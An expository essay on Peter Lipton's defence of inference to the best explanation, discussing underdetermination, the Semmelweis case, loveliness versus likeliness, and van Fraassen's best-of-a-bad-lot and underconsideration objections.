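# Does inference to the best explanation lead to the truth? Peter Lipton's argument, its critics, and theory choice under underdetermination

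## What is inference to the best explanation, and how does underdetermination threaten it?

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) means concluding that a hypothesis is true because, if true, it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. Detectives and doctors reason this way, and many philosophers believe that scientists do too when they choose between theories. Peter Lipton (1954–2007), who headed the Department of History and Philosophy of Science at Cambridge, wrote the best-known book on the idea. He thought that IBE describes much of what scientists do, and he defended the more contentious view that it can lead them towards the truth. That view has drawn sustained criticism, partly on the grounds that any body of evidence fits more than one theory.

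One of Lipton's examples comes from astronomy. Every chemical element absorbs and emits light at its own fixed wavelengths, so a star's spectrum contains a recognisable pattern of lines. In many stars the whole pattern is slightly closer to the red end of the spectrum than it is in a laboratory on Earth. Suppose that a hydrogen line with a laboratory wavelength of 656.3 nanometres appears at 656.5 in a star's spectrum. Light from a receding source is stretched, and a stretch of this size corresponds to a speed of about 90 kilometres a second, so the astronomer concludes that the star is receding at roughly that speed. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an article for a companion to the philosophy of science, Lipton (2000) gave a simple account of her reasoning, in which she infers the recession because it would be the best explanation of the red-shift.

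The measurement doesn't prove her conclusion. Gravity also reddens light as it climbs away from a massive body, so a white dwarf, the small and very dense remnant of a dead star, can show a redshift equivalent to tens of kilometres a second without receding. Astronomers have good ways of telling a white dwarf from an ordinary star, but each relies on further evidence and theory, and after every check some other explanation would still fit the data. When the evidence can be correct and the conclusion still false, philosophers call the inference inductive, in a broad sense that covers every respectable inference short of deductive proof.

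The recession explains the red-shift, and the red-shift is the astronomer's reason for believing in the recession. Lipton granted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless and common in science. On his account, scientists have to ask how well each hypothesis would explain the evidence before they can tell which ones to accept. This reverses a natural picture in which they first settle what is true and then use those truths to explain things.

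Older accounts of induction cope badly with the red-shift example. If induction were only a matter of expecting more of the same, the astronomer could infer the next star's red-shift from one star's, but could never infer motion from red-shift. The hypothetico-deductive model has a different problem. It lets a hypothesis gain support whenever something that follows from it turns out true, which is far too permissive. For example, "all ravens are black" entails that either all ravens are black or the sun will rise tomorrow. When the sun rises, the either-or statement is true, so the sunrise counts as support for the claim about ravens. IBE avoids both faults. It allows inferences to things nobody has observed, and it doesn't count the sunrise as support because the ravens' colour would not explain it.

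### The rule and its ancestry

The idea is usually traced to two sources. One is the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote of "abduction". His most exact statement of it is this: someone observes a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Cabrera, in the overview *Inference to the Best Explanation*, stresses how little this schema establishes. It does not compare the hypothesis with any rival, and it ends in a suspicion that someone could equally well have about an incompatible hypothesis. Many of Peirce's readers therefore take abduction to be a way of generating hypotheses, or of choosing which ones to pursue, rather than of establishing them. Other writers use "abduction" and "IBE" as synonyms, as does the rest of this discussion except where it concerns Peirce's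 own sense.

Gilbert Harman introduced the comparison between rival hypotheses in a 1965 paper, where he seems to have coined the phrase "inference to the best explanation". Harman's reasoner starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, and concludes that this hypothesis is true. Several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, so the reasoner must be able to reject all the others first. Harman argued that even plain generalisation is a special case of this rule. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what they have seen.

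Harman's phrase is a little misleading, because scientists sometimes believe none of the explanations on offer and sometimes believe several that do not conflict. Lipton therefore read it as shorthand for a longer rule, that one should infer the best of the available competing explanations, and only if it is good enough. He admitted that "good enough" was hard to define precisely. The word "available" will matter as much, since scientists cannot choose a theory that nobody has thought of.

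Inference to the best explanation compares potential explanations. A potential explanation is one that would account for the evidence if it were true; an actual explanation also has to be true. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they believed escaped from burning things. This was a potential explanation but never an actual one, since there is no phlogiston. If only true explanations could be compared, scientists would have to know which hypotheses were true before they could use the rule. Apologetics 315's *Book Review* (2010) quotes Lipton's view that people infer that the best of the available potential explanations "is an actual explanation". The dispute is over this step from potential to actual.

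### Describing an inference and justifying it

Lipton distinguished two problems for a theory of scientific inference. The problem of description is to state the principles scientists actually use to weigh evidence. The problem of justification is to show that those principles are sound, for instance that they tend to select true hypotheses and reject false ones. Solving one problem need not help solve the other. For example, a psychologist might describe exactly how gamblers estimate their chances without giving anyone a reason to trust the estimates.

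Lipton put most of his effort into description. Lyons (2006), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a review of the second edition of Lipton's book, places the book's treatment of justification in its last three chapters. Lipton also conceded that IBE does not answer David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that nobody can justify induction. Hume argued that a deductive argument cannot show induction to be reliable, because past observations never guarantee future ones, and that an inductive argument would assume the reliability it was meant to establish. The debate about truth therefore grants more than Hume did. It accepts that scientists have some skill in judging evidence, and asks whether that skill is enough to give them reason to think a theory is true.

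### Underdetermination

Underdetermination is the situation in which the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pressed the point hardest. Curve-fitting shows it at its barest. Suppose that three measurements give the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line y = x passes through all three. So does every curve of the form

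y = x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever number k may be, because the added term is zero at each of the three points. The curves part company elsewhere. At x = 3 the line predicts 3, and the curve with k = 1 predicts 9. A fourth measurement would rule out at least one of them, but infinitely many curves pass through any four points as well.

How much underdetermination threatens IBE depends on which of two claims a critic is making. The first is that there are always rival theories that fit the data. Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, regarded this as a truism, since it amounts to saying that the step from evidence to theory is inductive, and IBE is meant for choosing among theories that all fit the data. The serious claim is that for any theory there is some competitor, perhaps one that nobody has yet proposed, which the evidence supports equally well, and that collecting more evidence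 will never change this. If so, a theory ranks alone at the top only because nobody has thought of its equally well-supported rivals.

In IBE, two hypotheses tie when they explain the evidence equally well. But IBE faces a problem even without a tie. Almost anyone would draw the straight line through the three points and say they chose it because it is simple. Their preference for simple explanations singles out the line, since the evidence does not. That preference is a reason to believe the line only if simpler explanations are generally more likely to be true, and the three points can't show that.

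Some scholars respond by setting aside the question of truth. In *The truth about science*, a lecture to the Royal Society, Lipton (2005) described how historians and sociologists of science often want to know why a community chose one theory over another that would have fitted the data equally well. Since the data can't explain that choice, historians look to social and psychological causes. Philosophers have mostly been less willing to set truth aside.

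### Realism, approximate truth and constructive empiricism

Scientific realism is the view that science aims at the truth about both observable and unobservable things, and that there are grounds to think it often gets near it. Lipton compared a realist's theory to a map, which represents a territory that does not depend on the map-maker. Realists need not hold that any present theory is entirely correct, but on his account they do hold that later theories tend to be more comprehensive and closer to the truth than the ones they replace. Lipton was strongly drawn to realism but acknowledged that underdetermination threatens it directly, because a realist needs some reason to think that the theory scientists have chosen is nearer the truth than others that would have fitted the evidence equally well.

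Any claim that science gets closer to the truth depends on the notion of approximate truth, which is itself unclear. A theory is approximately true if it is strictly false but close to the truth. For example, the statement that planets move in ellipses is false, because the planets pull one another slightly off course, but it is much nearer the truth than the statement that they move in circles. Lipton called the notion "surprisingly obscure" and thought that philosophers had no satisfactory general account of it. Two theories are fairly easy to compare when they differ over the shape of an orbit, but far harder to compare when they differ over what exists. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, caloric, and had real success in doing so. Since there is no such fluid, some philosophers deny that the theory could have been even roughly true, however accurate its numerical results.

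The best-known alternative to realism is the constructive empiricism of Bas van Fraassen, who is also a leading critic of IBE. On this view, science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning true about everything that can be observed. Van Fraassen distinguishes believing a theory from accepting it, which means believing only what it implies about observable things. A constructive empiricist astronomer could use the theory of the hydrogen atom to predict where the spectral lines fall, trust every prediction, and remain agnostic about whether atoms exist. Empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including what nobody has looked at yet, so believing that a theory is empirically adequate still goes well beyond the data. Constructive empiricism therefore reduces underdetermination without removing it. A constructive empiricist need not choose between theories that differ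 only about unobservable things, but still has to choose between the straight line and the curve, which disagree about the next measurement.

Lipton thought IBE was compatible with constructive empiricism, although the two seem opposed. Someone could use explanation to guide every choice of theory and conclude each time only that the chosen theory is empirically adequate, provided that false theories can explain. So even if scientists reason by IBE, it takes a further argument to show that their reasoning reaches the truth about atoms.

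### What "convergence" covers

"Convergence argument" is a label for the arguments that Lipton offered at this point. In his 1993 paper he used the word "truth-tropic", modelled on "phototropic", which describes a plant that bends towards light. He called the replacement of theories truth-tropic if each later theory is more likely to be correct than the one it replaces. The 2004 edition of his *Inference to the Best Explanation* may apply the word to more than the replacement of theories. According to the abstract of a *Review Symposium* on the book, the new material includes an argument that explanatory virtues, the features that make explanations good, such as simplicity, are truth-tropic. The publisher's summary is less precise and says that the book defends the claim that this kind of inference "can take us towards the truth".

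The label covers three claims, which can stand or fall separately:

- Explanations that would give more understanding if they were true (the "lovelier" ones, in Lipton's vocabulary) tend also to be likelier to be true.
- Scientists who reliably rank the theories they have, and who keep exchanging the current one for a likelier one, improve their chance of holding a true theory.
- Scientists judge new theories with the help of theories they already accept, and could not do it reliably unless most of those accepted theories were already near the truth.

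Only the claim about understanding is specific to IBE. The claims about ranking and about accepted theories would apply equally to scientists who ranked theories by a method unrelated to explanation.

The claim about accepted theories is the strongest. Repeatedly ranking theories may move scientists towards the truth without bringing them close to it. A theory with one chance in a thousand of being true is far more probable than a theory with one chance in a million, but it is still almost certainly false. If scientists can judge reliably only when most of their background theories are near the truth, however, then those who judge reliably have already come much of the way. Lipton relied mainly on this claim because he thought that appealing to truth-tropic change alone conceded too much to the sceptic. He kept the argument in the 2004 edition, where he used it against van Fraassen's worry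 that every theory anyone has thought of may be false. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, holds that it does nothing to answer that worry.

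## Why would the explanation that gives most understanding be the true one?

Lipton's claim about understanding depends on what "best" means in "inference to the best explanation". In Molière's last comedy, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. He is almost certainly right, but the examiners learn nothing from his explanation. A pharmacologist who says that opium contains morphine, which binds to receptors on nerve cells and reduces their activity, is more likely to be wrong but explains far more.

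Lipton used the opium example to separate two ways an explanation can be good. An explanation is likely if it is probably true, and lovely if it would provide a great deal of understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue is likely but not lovely. Conspiracy theories tend to be lovely and unlikely, since a hidden plot would make sense of dozens of apparently unrelated events, but there is usually no plot.

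If "best" meant "likeliest", inference to the best explanation would be nearly empty. Scientists do infer the hypothesis they judge likeliest, but a theory of inference should explain how they reach that judgement. Lipton compared "infer the likeliest explanation" to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which doesn't explain how they do it. He therefore took "best" to mean "loveliest". On this reading, scientists ask which hypothesis would make most sense of the evidence if it were true, and treat the answer as a sign of which is probably true.

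Lipton's slogan was that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science* (Walker 2008), a doctoral thesis that defends a version of Lipton's account, points out that this can mean either that people rely on loveliness when they judge what is likely, or that lovely explanations tend to be true. The first meaning belongs to the problem of description, and most of Lipton's arguments support it rather than the second.

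### Three challenges

Even the descriptive claim needs a lot of defence. Lipton set out to identify the features that make explanations lovely, to show that lovely explanations match the ones scientists judge likely, and to show that loveliness guides those judgements rather than merely accompanying them.

Lipton's candidates for the explanatory virtues, the features that make an explanation lovely, included scope (covering more kinds of phenomena), precision (covering them more exactly), mechanism (describing more of how the cause produces the effect), unification (tracing apparently unrelated things to a common source) and simplicity (simplifying the overall picture of the world). Each makes an explanation better, other things being equal. In the 2004 book he also counts fruitfulness and fit with what scientists already believe.

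Several of these virtues are hard to pin down. Lipton acknowledged the suspicion that simplicity depends on how people write a hypothesis down, not on the hypothesis itself. On ordinary graph paper, for example, the line y = x + 1 has a simpler equation than the circle x² + y² = 1. In polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance r from the origin and its angle θ, the circle becomes r = 1 and the line becomes r = 1/(sin θ − cos θ). It is also unclear whether precision adds understanding. The book chapter *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation* asks whether the numbers in Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 mathematical model of the nerve impulse helped them understand the impulse better or only gave them stronger confirmation of ideas they already understood. Lipton never explained what "understanding more" means, so his account doesn't settle the question.

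Lipton had much more to say about explanations that answer a question of the form "why this rather than that?". A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Untreated syphilis can lead to paresis, a form of partial paralysis. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, that may explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, but it can't explain why Smith rather than Doe did if Doe also had untreated syphilis. Lipton's general rule, the Difference Condition, is that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the thing that happened which has no counterpart in the case where it didn't.

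### Why this ward and not that one?

Lipton's main example is a medical investigation that depended almost entirely on a contrast. In 1846 Ignaz Semmelweis became an assistant in obstetrics at the General Hospital in Vienna, which had two labour wards. Medical students trained in one and midwives in the other. Childbed fever, which was almost always fatal, killed far more patients in the students' ward. Bird's *Eliminative Abduction* gives the mortality rates for 1841 to 1846 as 9.92% in the students' ward and 3.88% in the midwives'.

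Many physicians blamed "epidemic influences", meaning bad air and weather over a whole district. But the two wards were in the same hospital and had the same air. Overcrowding was no better an explanation, because women had learned to avoid the students' ward and the midwives' ward was the more crowded of the two. Neither idea contradicted the figures. A doctor could still believe that bad air was one cause among several, along with a patient's general health. But neither idea identified anything that the students' ward had and the midwives' ward lacked.

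Some other suggestions could explain why more women died of childbed fever in the students' ward than in the midwives' ward. Perhaps the students examined women more roughly than the midwives did, though Semmelweis thought any such injury minor compared with the injuries of childbirth. Perhaps the priest frightened the patients when he walked through the students' ward on his way to the dying. Semmelweis persuaded him to take another route, but the deaths continued. Women in the students' ward gave birth on their backs, so Semmelweis had them lie on their sides, but the deaths still continued.

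Then in early 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died of a wound he had received during a post-mortem examination. His symptoms were those of childbed fever, and his own autopsy revealed the same lesions. Semmelweis noticed that the students, unlike the midwives, came to the ward after dissecting corpses. He inferred that the students were carrying what he called cadaveric matter to the patients on their hands, and made them wash in chlorinated water before each examination. Mortality in the students' ward fell to roughly the level of the midwives' ward. From 1847 to 1858 the rates were 3.57% in the students' ward and 3.05% in the midwives' ward.

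On Lipton's reading, Semmelweis accepted the infection hypothesis because it explained two contrasts that its rivals could not: why women died in one ward rather than the other, and why they died there before the hand-washing rather than after it. The evidence also supported this hypothesis best, so the case illustrates the match between loveliness and judged likeliness. Lipton thought controlled experiments generally work this way. An experimenter who gives a drug to one group and withholds it from another creates a contrast that, if all goes well, only the drug can explain.

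### Did loveliness do the work?

Bird accepts most of this history but thinks it is a poor example of inference to the loveliest explanation. Lipton never said what made the infection hypothesis lovelier than its rivals, and Bird argues that he didn't need to, because Semmelweis did not rank his hypotheses but refuted every one except the last. Bird calls this "Holmesian inference", after Sherlock Holmes's advice to eliminate the impossible and accept whatever remains. It deduces that the remaining hypothesis is true from the premises that the difference between the wards has some explanation, that only these hypotheses could explain it, and that all but one are false. Lipton's own Difference Condition gives Bird some support. Overcrowding did not set the students' ward apart, so by that condition it is no explanation of the difference at all, rather than a poor one.

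Alex Broadbent has defended Lipton on this point, in a reply that Bird quotes. Rerouting the priest did not strictly refute the idea that he was to blame. The harm he did might have been slow to wear off, or his sudden absence might have alarmed the patients as much as his presence had. Nobody took such possibilities seriously, and Broadbent's explanation is that they are "incredibly unlovely". He seems right that the evidence alone did not exclude them. It is less clear that they were excluded for offering too little understanding, since a doctor could simply have thought them very improbable.

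The Semmelweis case also shows that a more informative explanation can be less accurate than a vaguer one. Bird distinguishes two claims: that the students were infecting women with something that washing removed, and that this something was cadaveric matter. The evidence established only the first. The second gave more detail about the mechanism, which is one of Lipton's virtues, but it was strictly false. It did not explain the deaths in the midwives' ward, where nobody had been handling corpses, so Semmelweis had to suppose that those women had infected themselves with decaying matter from inside their own bodies. If so, women who gave birth at home should have died at a similar rate, but only about 0.5% of them did. His explanation was still close enough to the truth to save lives.

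An explanation that adds detail usually gives more understanding, but each added detail is one more thing that could be false. "The students infected the patients with cadaveric matter" cannot be more probable than "the students infected the patients". This is not a problem for IBE when the two claims do not compete, just as a pharmacologist can accept both dormitive virtue and morphine as explanations of why opium causes sleep. So loveliness can guide only choices between rivals, and only if the lovelier rival does not get its loveliness from extra guesses.

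The hardest of Lipton's three challenges is to show that loveliness guides scientists rather than merely accompanying what does, and he saw that meeting the other two makes it harder. Semmelweis's reasoning also fits John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds causes by comparing cases that are alike in every respect but one, and Mill's rule doesn't mention explanation. The preference for precise hypotheses may likewise come from probability theory, because a precise prediction is less likely to come true by luck. The more closely Lipton could match explanatory virtues to judgements of likeliness, the more closely those virtues would also match these other considerations, and a critic could then argue that the other considerations are what guide scientists.

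His main reply was that we need to explain why the hypotheses that scientists judge likeliest are also the ones that would give most understanding. He compared this match to the fit between organisms and their environments. Darwin explained that fit by natural selection, since organisms that suit their environment are the ones that survive and breed. Similarly, if scientists select hypotheses for their explanatory virtues, the ones they judge likeliest will be lovely. Lipton concluded that, unless an opponent can explain the match better, loveliness guides scientists' judgments of likeliness.

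This is a reasonable argument about scientists, though it is itself an inference to the best explanation and will persuade only people who are willing to reason that way. It does not show that what scientists believe is true. Suppose a school of astrologers always favoured whichever horoscope made most sense of a client's life. The explanations they found lovely would perfectly match the ones they were confident in, for exactly the reason Lipton gave, but the horoscopes would still be worthless. The environment does the selecting in Darwin's case, as when a badly camouflaged moth gets eaten, but Lipton's scientists select by their own standards, and the analogy gives no reason to think those standards are good.

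Eric Barnes also offered a different explanation of the match between loveliness and likeliness. In a 1995 paper that Walker discusses at length, he imagined that a man called Harry has hit one dog, Fido, rather than another, Bozo. One explanation is that Fido had bitten him and Bozo had not, and another is that Fido reminded him of a dog he had as a child. The bite is the lovelier explanation, because everyone knows how a bite might provoke a blow, and it is also the likelier one. Barnes thought it was likelier only because experience had taught us that people lash out when hurt. To test this, he gave the childhood story an equally full mechanism, in which the old pet had made friends with Harry's worst enemy and Harry had suppressed his rage for years until the sight of Fido released it. According to Barnes, the two stories would now give equal understanding, yet we would still think the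 bite more probable. On his account, our knowledge of causes makes some explanations both likely and lovely, so loveliness need not guide our inferences.

Barnes made the same point about a seventeenth-century treatment for sword wounds. Some physicians rubbed a "sympathetic powder" on the sword and left the wound alone, and their patients recovered faster than others. The powder did nothing, but the standard treatments were so harmful that patients did better without them. We reject the powder as the explanation because, given everything we know, powder on a sword cannot heal a distant wound. On Barnes's view, that knowledge is enough, and we do not also need to notice that the explanation is unlovely.

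Walker replies that what people already believe helps to determine which explanations they find lovely. The childhood story is less lovely than the bite because its mechanism is less familiar in cases involving dogs, so our evidence about bites is part of our sense of loveliness and not a rival to it. This preserves the idea that loveliness guides inference, but the more background knowledge we include in loveliness, the closer "infer the loveliest explanation" comes to "infer the one that fits best with what you already know", which is much less distinctive than Lipton's original claim. Walker denies that the claim becomes trivial, arguing that simplicity, unification and the rest remain different ideas from probability even if background beliefs settle how people apply them.

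Barnes's other criticism was that the virtues measure understanding only if the world is of the right kind. To understand an event, he held, is to know its causes. If the world's causes had no unity, a fragmented theory would give complete understanding and a unified one would be wrong. Lipton answered that understanding depends on how we describe causes as well as on which ones we cite, and that a chaotic world would be harder to understand. Walker quotes his conclusion: "Some possible worlds make more sense than others." This is a good answer to Barnes, but it concedes that in some worlds the loveliest explanation would be false, so Lipton needed to give a reason to think that ours isn't one of them.

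In his second edition, Lipton also proposed that loveliness helps people estimate probabilities. *The Lovely and the Probable* (Hitchcock 2007) concentrates on the new material in that edition, and Walker reports that Hitchcock found both merits and faults in the proposal.

### Two objections with literary names

Lipton named the two objections that most directly concern truth. Hungerford's objection is named after the novelist Margaret Hungerford, who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. If loveliness is too, then two scientists with different tastes will infer different things from the same evidence, and loveliness can't be tracking anything objective. Voltaire's objection recalls Dr Pangloss, the tutor in *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. Even if every scientist agreed about which explanation was loveliest, we would still need a reason to think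 that ours is the "loveliest of all possible worlds", as Lipton put it.

Part of his answer to Hungerford, as Walker reports it from the 2004 book, was that good inference varies from person to person anyway. People differ in their evidence, their background beliefs and their views about how much weight a piece of evidence should carry, so an account of inference ought to allow for some variation. He added that much of the apparent disagreement about explanations is harmless. After a car crash, an engineer may ask why the driver skidded at this bend rather than the last one, and cite ice. A doctor may ask why the driver died rather than the passenger, and cite a missing seat belt. Both can be right because they have asked about different contrasts.

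This addresses disagreements that come from different evidence or different questions, but not the case where two scientists share all their evidence, ask the same question, and still disagree because one values simplicity and the other precision. Walker makes a similar complaint, that relativity to an audience is only one kind of subjectivity. Lipton's reply also shows at most that IBE accurately describes how people infer, including how their inferences vary. If that variation does harm, we still need to know whether scientists would do better with a different standard.

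Lipton's main reply to Voltaire's objection was that it is Hume's problem of induction again. Since that problem affects every inductive method, the mystery of why IBE succeeds is not a special fault of IBE. He also warned that an accurate account of inference shouldn't make people out to be more reliable than they are, since psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in reasoning, such as ignoring how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive test for it.

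The comparison with Hume answers only critics who doubt all induction. Most of Lipton's critics accept that the sun will rise tomorrow and doubt only that a theory's power to make sense of things is evidence for it. Walker, who sides with Lipton on IBE, agrees that the link between loveliness and truth needs clarifying in a way that the link between past and future cases does not, and finds that Lipton largely falls back on his description of how people infer. That description gives an argument of sorts. Human inference is on the whole fairly reliable and works by loveliness, so loveliness is a fairly reliable guide to truth. But Bird and Barnes give reasons to doubt that human inference works by loveliness, and its reliability is easy to check when it concerns broken vases or tomorrow's weather but much harder when it concerns things that nobody can observe.

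Walker tries to do better by drawing on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn held that scientists learn what a good solution looks like from exemplars, which are past solutions that a field treats as models. A field adopts its exemplars largely because they solved problems that others had failed to solve. So scientists' taste in explanations has already been shaped in part by which solutions worked. Bird outlines the same idea and adds the important condition that the exemplars must themselves contain a good deal of truth.

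An episode in astronomy shows how much that condition matters. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to the pull of an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Mercury also strayed, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. By the standards that Newton's successes had set, the two explanations were equally lovely. But Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's motion. The Newtonian standard was reliable where Newton's theory was close enough to the truth, and astronomers at the time could not tell from the explanation itself that Mercury lay outside that range.

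Le Verrier's failure also illustrates a narrower version of Voltaire's objection, one that Lipton took more seriously than the general version. A critic might grant that scientists are good at telling which of their explanations is most likely, but still doubt that it is true, because the true explanation may be one they haven't considered. In 1859, nobody had yet thought of the best explanation of Mercury's orbit.

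## Does ranking the available theories lead towards the truth?

Van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) turned the worry about unconsidered explanations into the best-known objection to IBE. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has proposed, and these may all be false, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot".

The objection depends on what it takes to believe something. For van Fraassen, believing a hypothesis means at least thinking it more likely true than false. Comparing the hypotheses in a set shows which is best, but to believe the best one, scientists must already think that the set probably contains the truth. He called the move from comparison to belief the ampliative step. If the best hypothesis is true, then the set contains a truth, so the best hypothesis can't be more probable than the claim that the set contains one. Someone who gives that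 claim a probability of 0.3 can't consistently give the best hypothesis more than 0.3, however far ahead of the others it is. This holds no matter how they judged the explanations, so a better account of loveliness wouldn't help.

Dellsén illustrates the problem with an example adapted from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and then their cheese disappears. They have thought of only three explanations: somebody is playing an elaborate prank, they are hallucinating and losing their memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but is still very improbable. Lipton's proviso that the best explanation must also be good enough would rule it out, but only for someone who can judge how good an explanation is and not just whether it is better than the others. We can see that this lot is bad because we have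 thought of the mouse, but scientists with a bad lot of theories would not know which explanation they were missing.

Philosophers disagree about how much van Fraassen was claiming. Stathis Psillos, a realist, took him to mean that the truth is more likely to lie outside the set than inside it, and Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, also gives the objection this strong form. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), with van Fraassen among them, replied to Psillos in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, stressing the words "may well be". On their reading, anyone who infers that the best explanation is true must give a reason to think the lot is good, and the critic doesn't have to show that it is bad. This weaker version is easier to defend and is all van Fraassen needed, since a person with no idea whether the truth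 is in the set has no reason to think it more than 50% likely to be there.

Part of the confusion comes from a second argument, in which van Fraassen did conclude that our best explanation is probably false. He supposed that many theories, most of which nobody has formulated, would explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. They contradict one another, so most of them are false. If we know nothing else that bears on the truth of our own theory, we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false class. He thought he knew what was wrong with this argument, but he held that believers in IBE couldn't answer it on their own terms. Ladyman and colleagues concede that he overstated his case, because he never showed that all those equally good rivals exist, but the bad-lot objection doesn't assume that they do.

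A natural answer to the objection is that scientists have a gift for thinking of true theories. Van Fraassen called this answer "privilege" and considered two grounds for it. One is that evolution has fitted our minds to nature. But natural selection preserves whatever helped our ancestors, which is no guide to whether our next theory about quarks will be true. He recalled that moths in industrial England grew darker because the pale ones were more vulnerable, not because moths had begun to produce more dark offspring. The other ground is Alvin Plantinga's suggestion that people made in God's image would be adapted to hit on the truth. Van Fraassen replied that God might have equipped us to tell love from lust without equipping us to speculate about quarks. These replies show only that the two arguments fail to establish the gift, not that scientists lack it.

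Another answer is that scientists have to choose from the theories they have. Van Fraassen agreed, but he thought circumstances can force people to act on the best option without forcing them to believe it is a good one. He borrowed an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the open. Both a fall and a night of exposure would almost certainly kill her. She rightly jumps, but that doesn't show she expects to get across.

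Even if a set of theories probably includes the truth, the best of them may be more likely false than true. To put numbers on another of van Fraassen's examples, suppose that a racegoer is 90% sure that one of the first six horses will win, and gives No. 1 a 20% chance and the other five 14% each. No. 1 is the most likely winner, but it will probably lose. So to believe the best theory, scientists need to think both that the truth is probably in the set and that the best theory has most of that probability.

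### Lipton's version of the objection

In 1993 Lipton restated the objection as the argument from underconsideration, which has two premises. The ranking premise is that scientists reliably rank the theories they have thought of by how likely they are to be true, but learn only the order. A more probable theory always ranks above a less probable one, and if anyone has thought of the true theory, it will probably rank first. The no-privilege premise is that scientists have no reason to think their way of producing theories makes it likely that a true one is among them. The sceptic concludes that the best available theory may be true, but that scientists can never have good reason to believe it.

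Lipton compared a scientist who believes the best available theory is true to someone who believes Jones will win the Olympics knowing only that he is the fastest miler in Britain. If they had timed Jones with a stopwatch, they could have compared him with runners he had never raced. From his races against other British runners, they can learn only the order of finish, and Jones might be the best of a slow generation. According to the ranking premise, scientists can likewise rank the available theories against each other but cannot judge how likely any of them is to be true.

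Scientific practice gives this premise some support. Lipton mentioned crucial experiments, which scientists design to test two theories that predict different results. During the solar eclipse of 1919, British astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bent starlight. Einstein's theory predicted a deflection of 1.75 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge, and a Newtonian calculation predicted half that. The measurements favoured Einstein's theory, but they couldn't show how it would have compared with one that nobody had proposed.

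A realist can deny one of the premises by insisting that scientists do judge theories absolutely or that they do have a knack for thinking of the truth. Lipton suspected that such denials might well be correct, but thought that merely asserting them would lead to a standoff. He preferred to start from the ranking premise, which the sceptic had already granted. In his opinion, this premise assumes scientists have more skill than any sensible realist would claim for them.

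That concession distinguishes this sceptic from Hume. Suppose somebody has murdered a passenger on a ship. A follower of Hume denies that fingerprints or any other clues give the detective a reason to suspect one person more than another. A sceptic who argues from underconsideration allows that the detective can always tell which of two suspects is more likely to be guilty, but points out that she has questioned only six passengers and doesn't know how many are on board.

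A sceptic who relies on underdetermination has a different complaint, that for any suspect there is someone else whom the clues fit equally well. A full passenger list would remove the detective's underconsideration, because she could question everybody, but it would not break a tie between two people on the list. Similarly, Lipton noted that underconsideration would vanish if scientists knew every possible theory, whereas underdetermination would remain even if they also knew all possible data. Underconsideration also doesn't require any ties, since the detective's best suspect may fit the clues much better than the other five and still be innocent.

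Van Fraassen aimed his objection at IBE, but Lipton pointed out that it applies to any method that only compares theories, whether or not the method involves explanation. He also thought that it applied to constructive empiricism, since scientists might never have thought of a theory that is right about everything observable. Ladyman and colleagues reply that the worry is much smaller for constructive empiricism. If every theory has indefinitely many rivals that agree with it about all observable matters, then many theories are empirically adequate and at most one of them is true, so a realist must assume far more privilege than an empiricist. They are right about the direction of the difference, because a true theory is also empirically adequate, so a set is at least as likely to contain an adequate theory as a true one. But counting the adequate theories doesn't show how likely scientists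 are to think of one, and that chance might also be below a half.

K. Brad Wray defends the argument against Lipton in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* (2008), but concludes only that scientists aren't entitled to think their best theory's claims about unobservable things are likely to be true. This narrower conclusion threatens realism but not constructive empiricism. However, his reason is that scientists only ever consider some of the theories that could account for the data, and this seems to apply just as well to theories that disagree about future observations.

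### Likelier than the last one

The ranking premise still seems to allow realists to make the truth-tropic claim that each theory scientists adopt is more likely to be true than the one it replaces. This is the weakest of Lipton's claims about convergence, but it would allow science to progress towards the truth even if scientists were never entitled to say they had reached it. Lipton called this view "inductively-boosted Popperianism" because Karl Popper also thought science could progress without scientists being justified in believing their theories, though he denied that evidence could make a theory more probable.

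How strong the claim is depends on what reliable ranking means. Dellsén distinguishes ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them from ranking them by how close they are to the truth. The two orders can differ, because evidence can mislead. When Alfred Wegener proposed in the 1910s that the continents drift, the evidence arguably favoured the established view that they are fixed, partly because the continents could not move as fast as his theory sometimes required. If so, geologists who rejected drift ranked the theories correctly by the evidence but not by closeness to the truth. They could not check the truth directly, so a sceptic will grant only that scientists rank theories reliably by the evidence.

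If reliable ranking means following the evidence, the truth-tropic claim is only that each new theory is better supported than its predecessor by the evidence scientists have when they switch. Their best theory need not become more probable over time. By 1920 physicists had good reason to think Einstein's theory of gravity more likely to be true than Newton's. But they had also just seen Newton's theory fail after more than two hundred years, so they may well have had less reason to be confident in Einstein's theory than physicists in 1850 seemed to have in Newton's.

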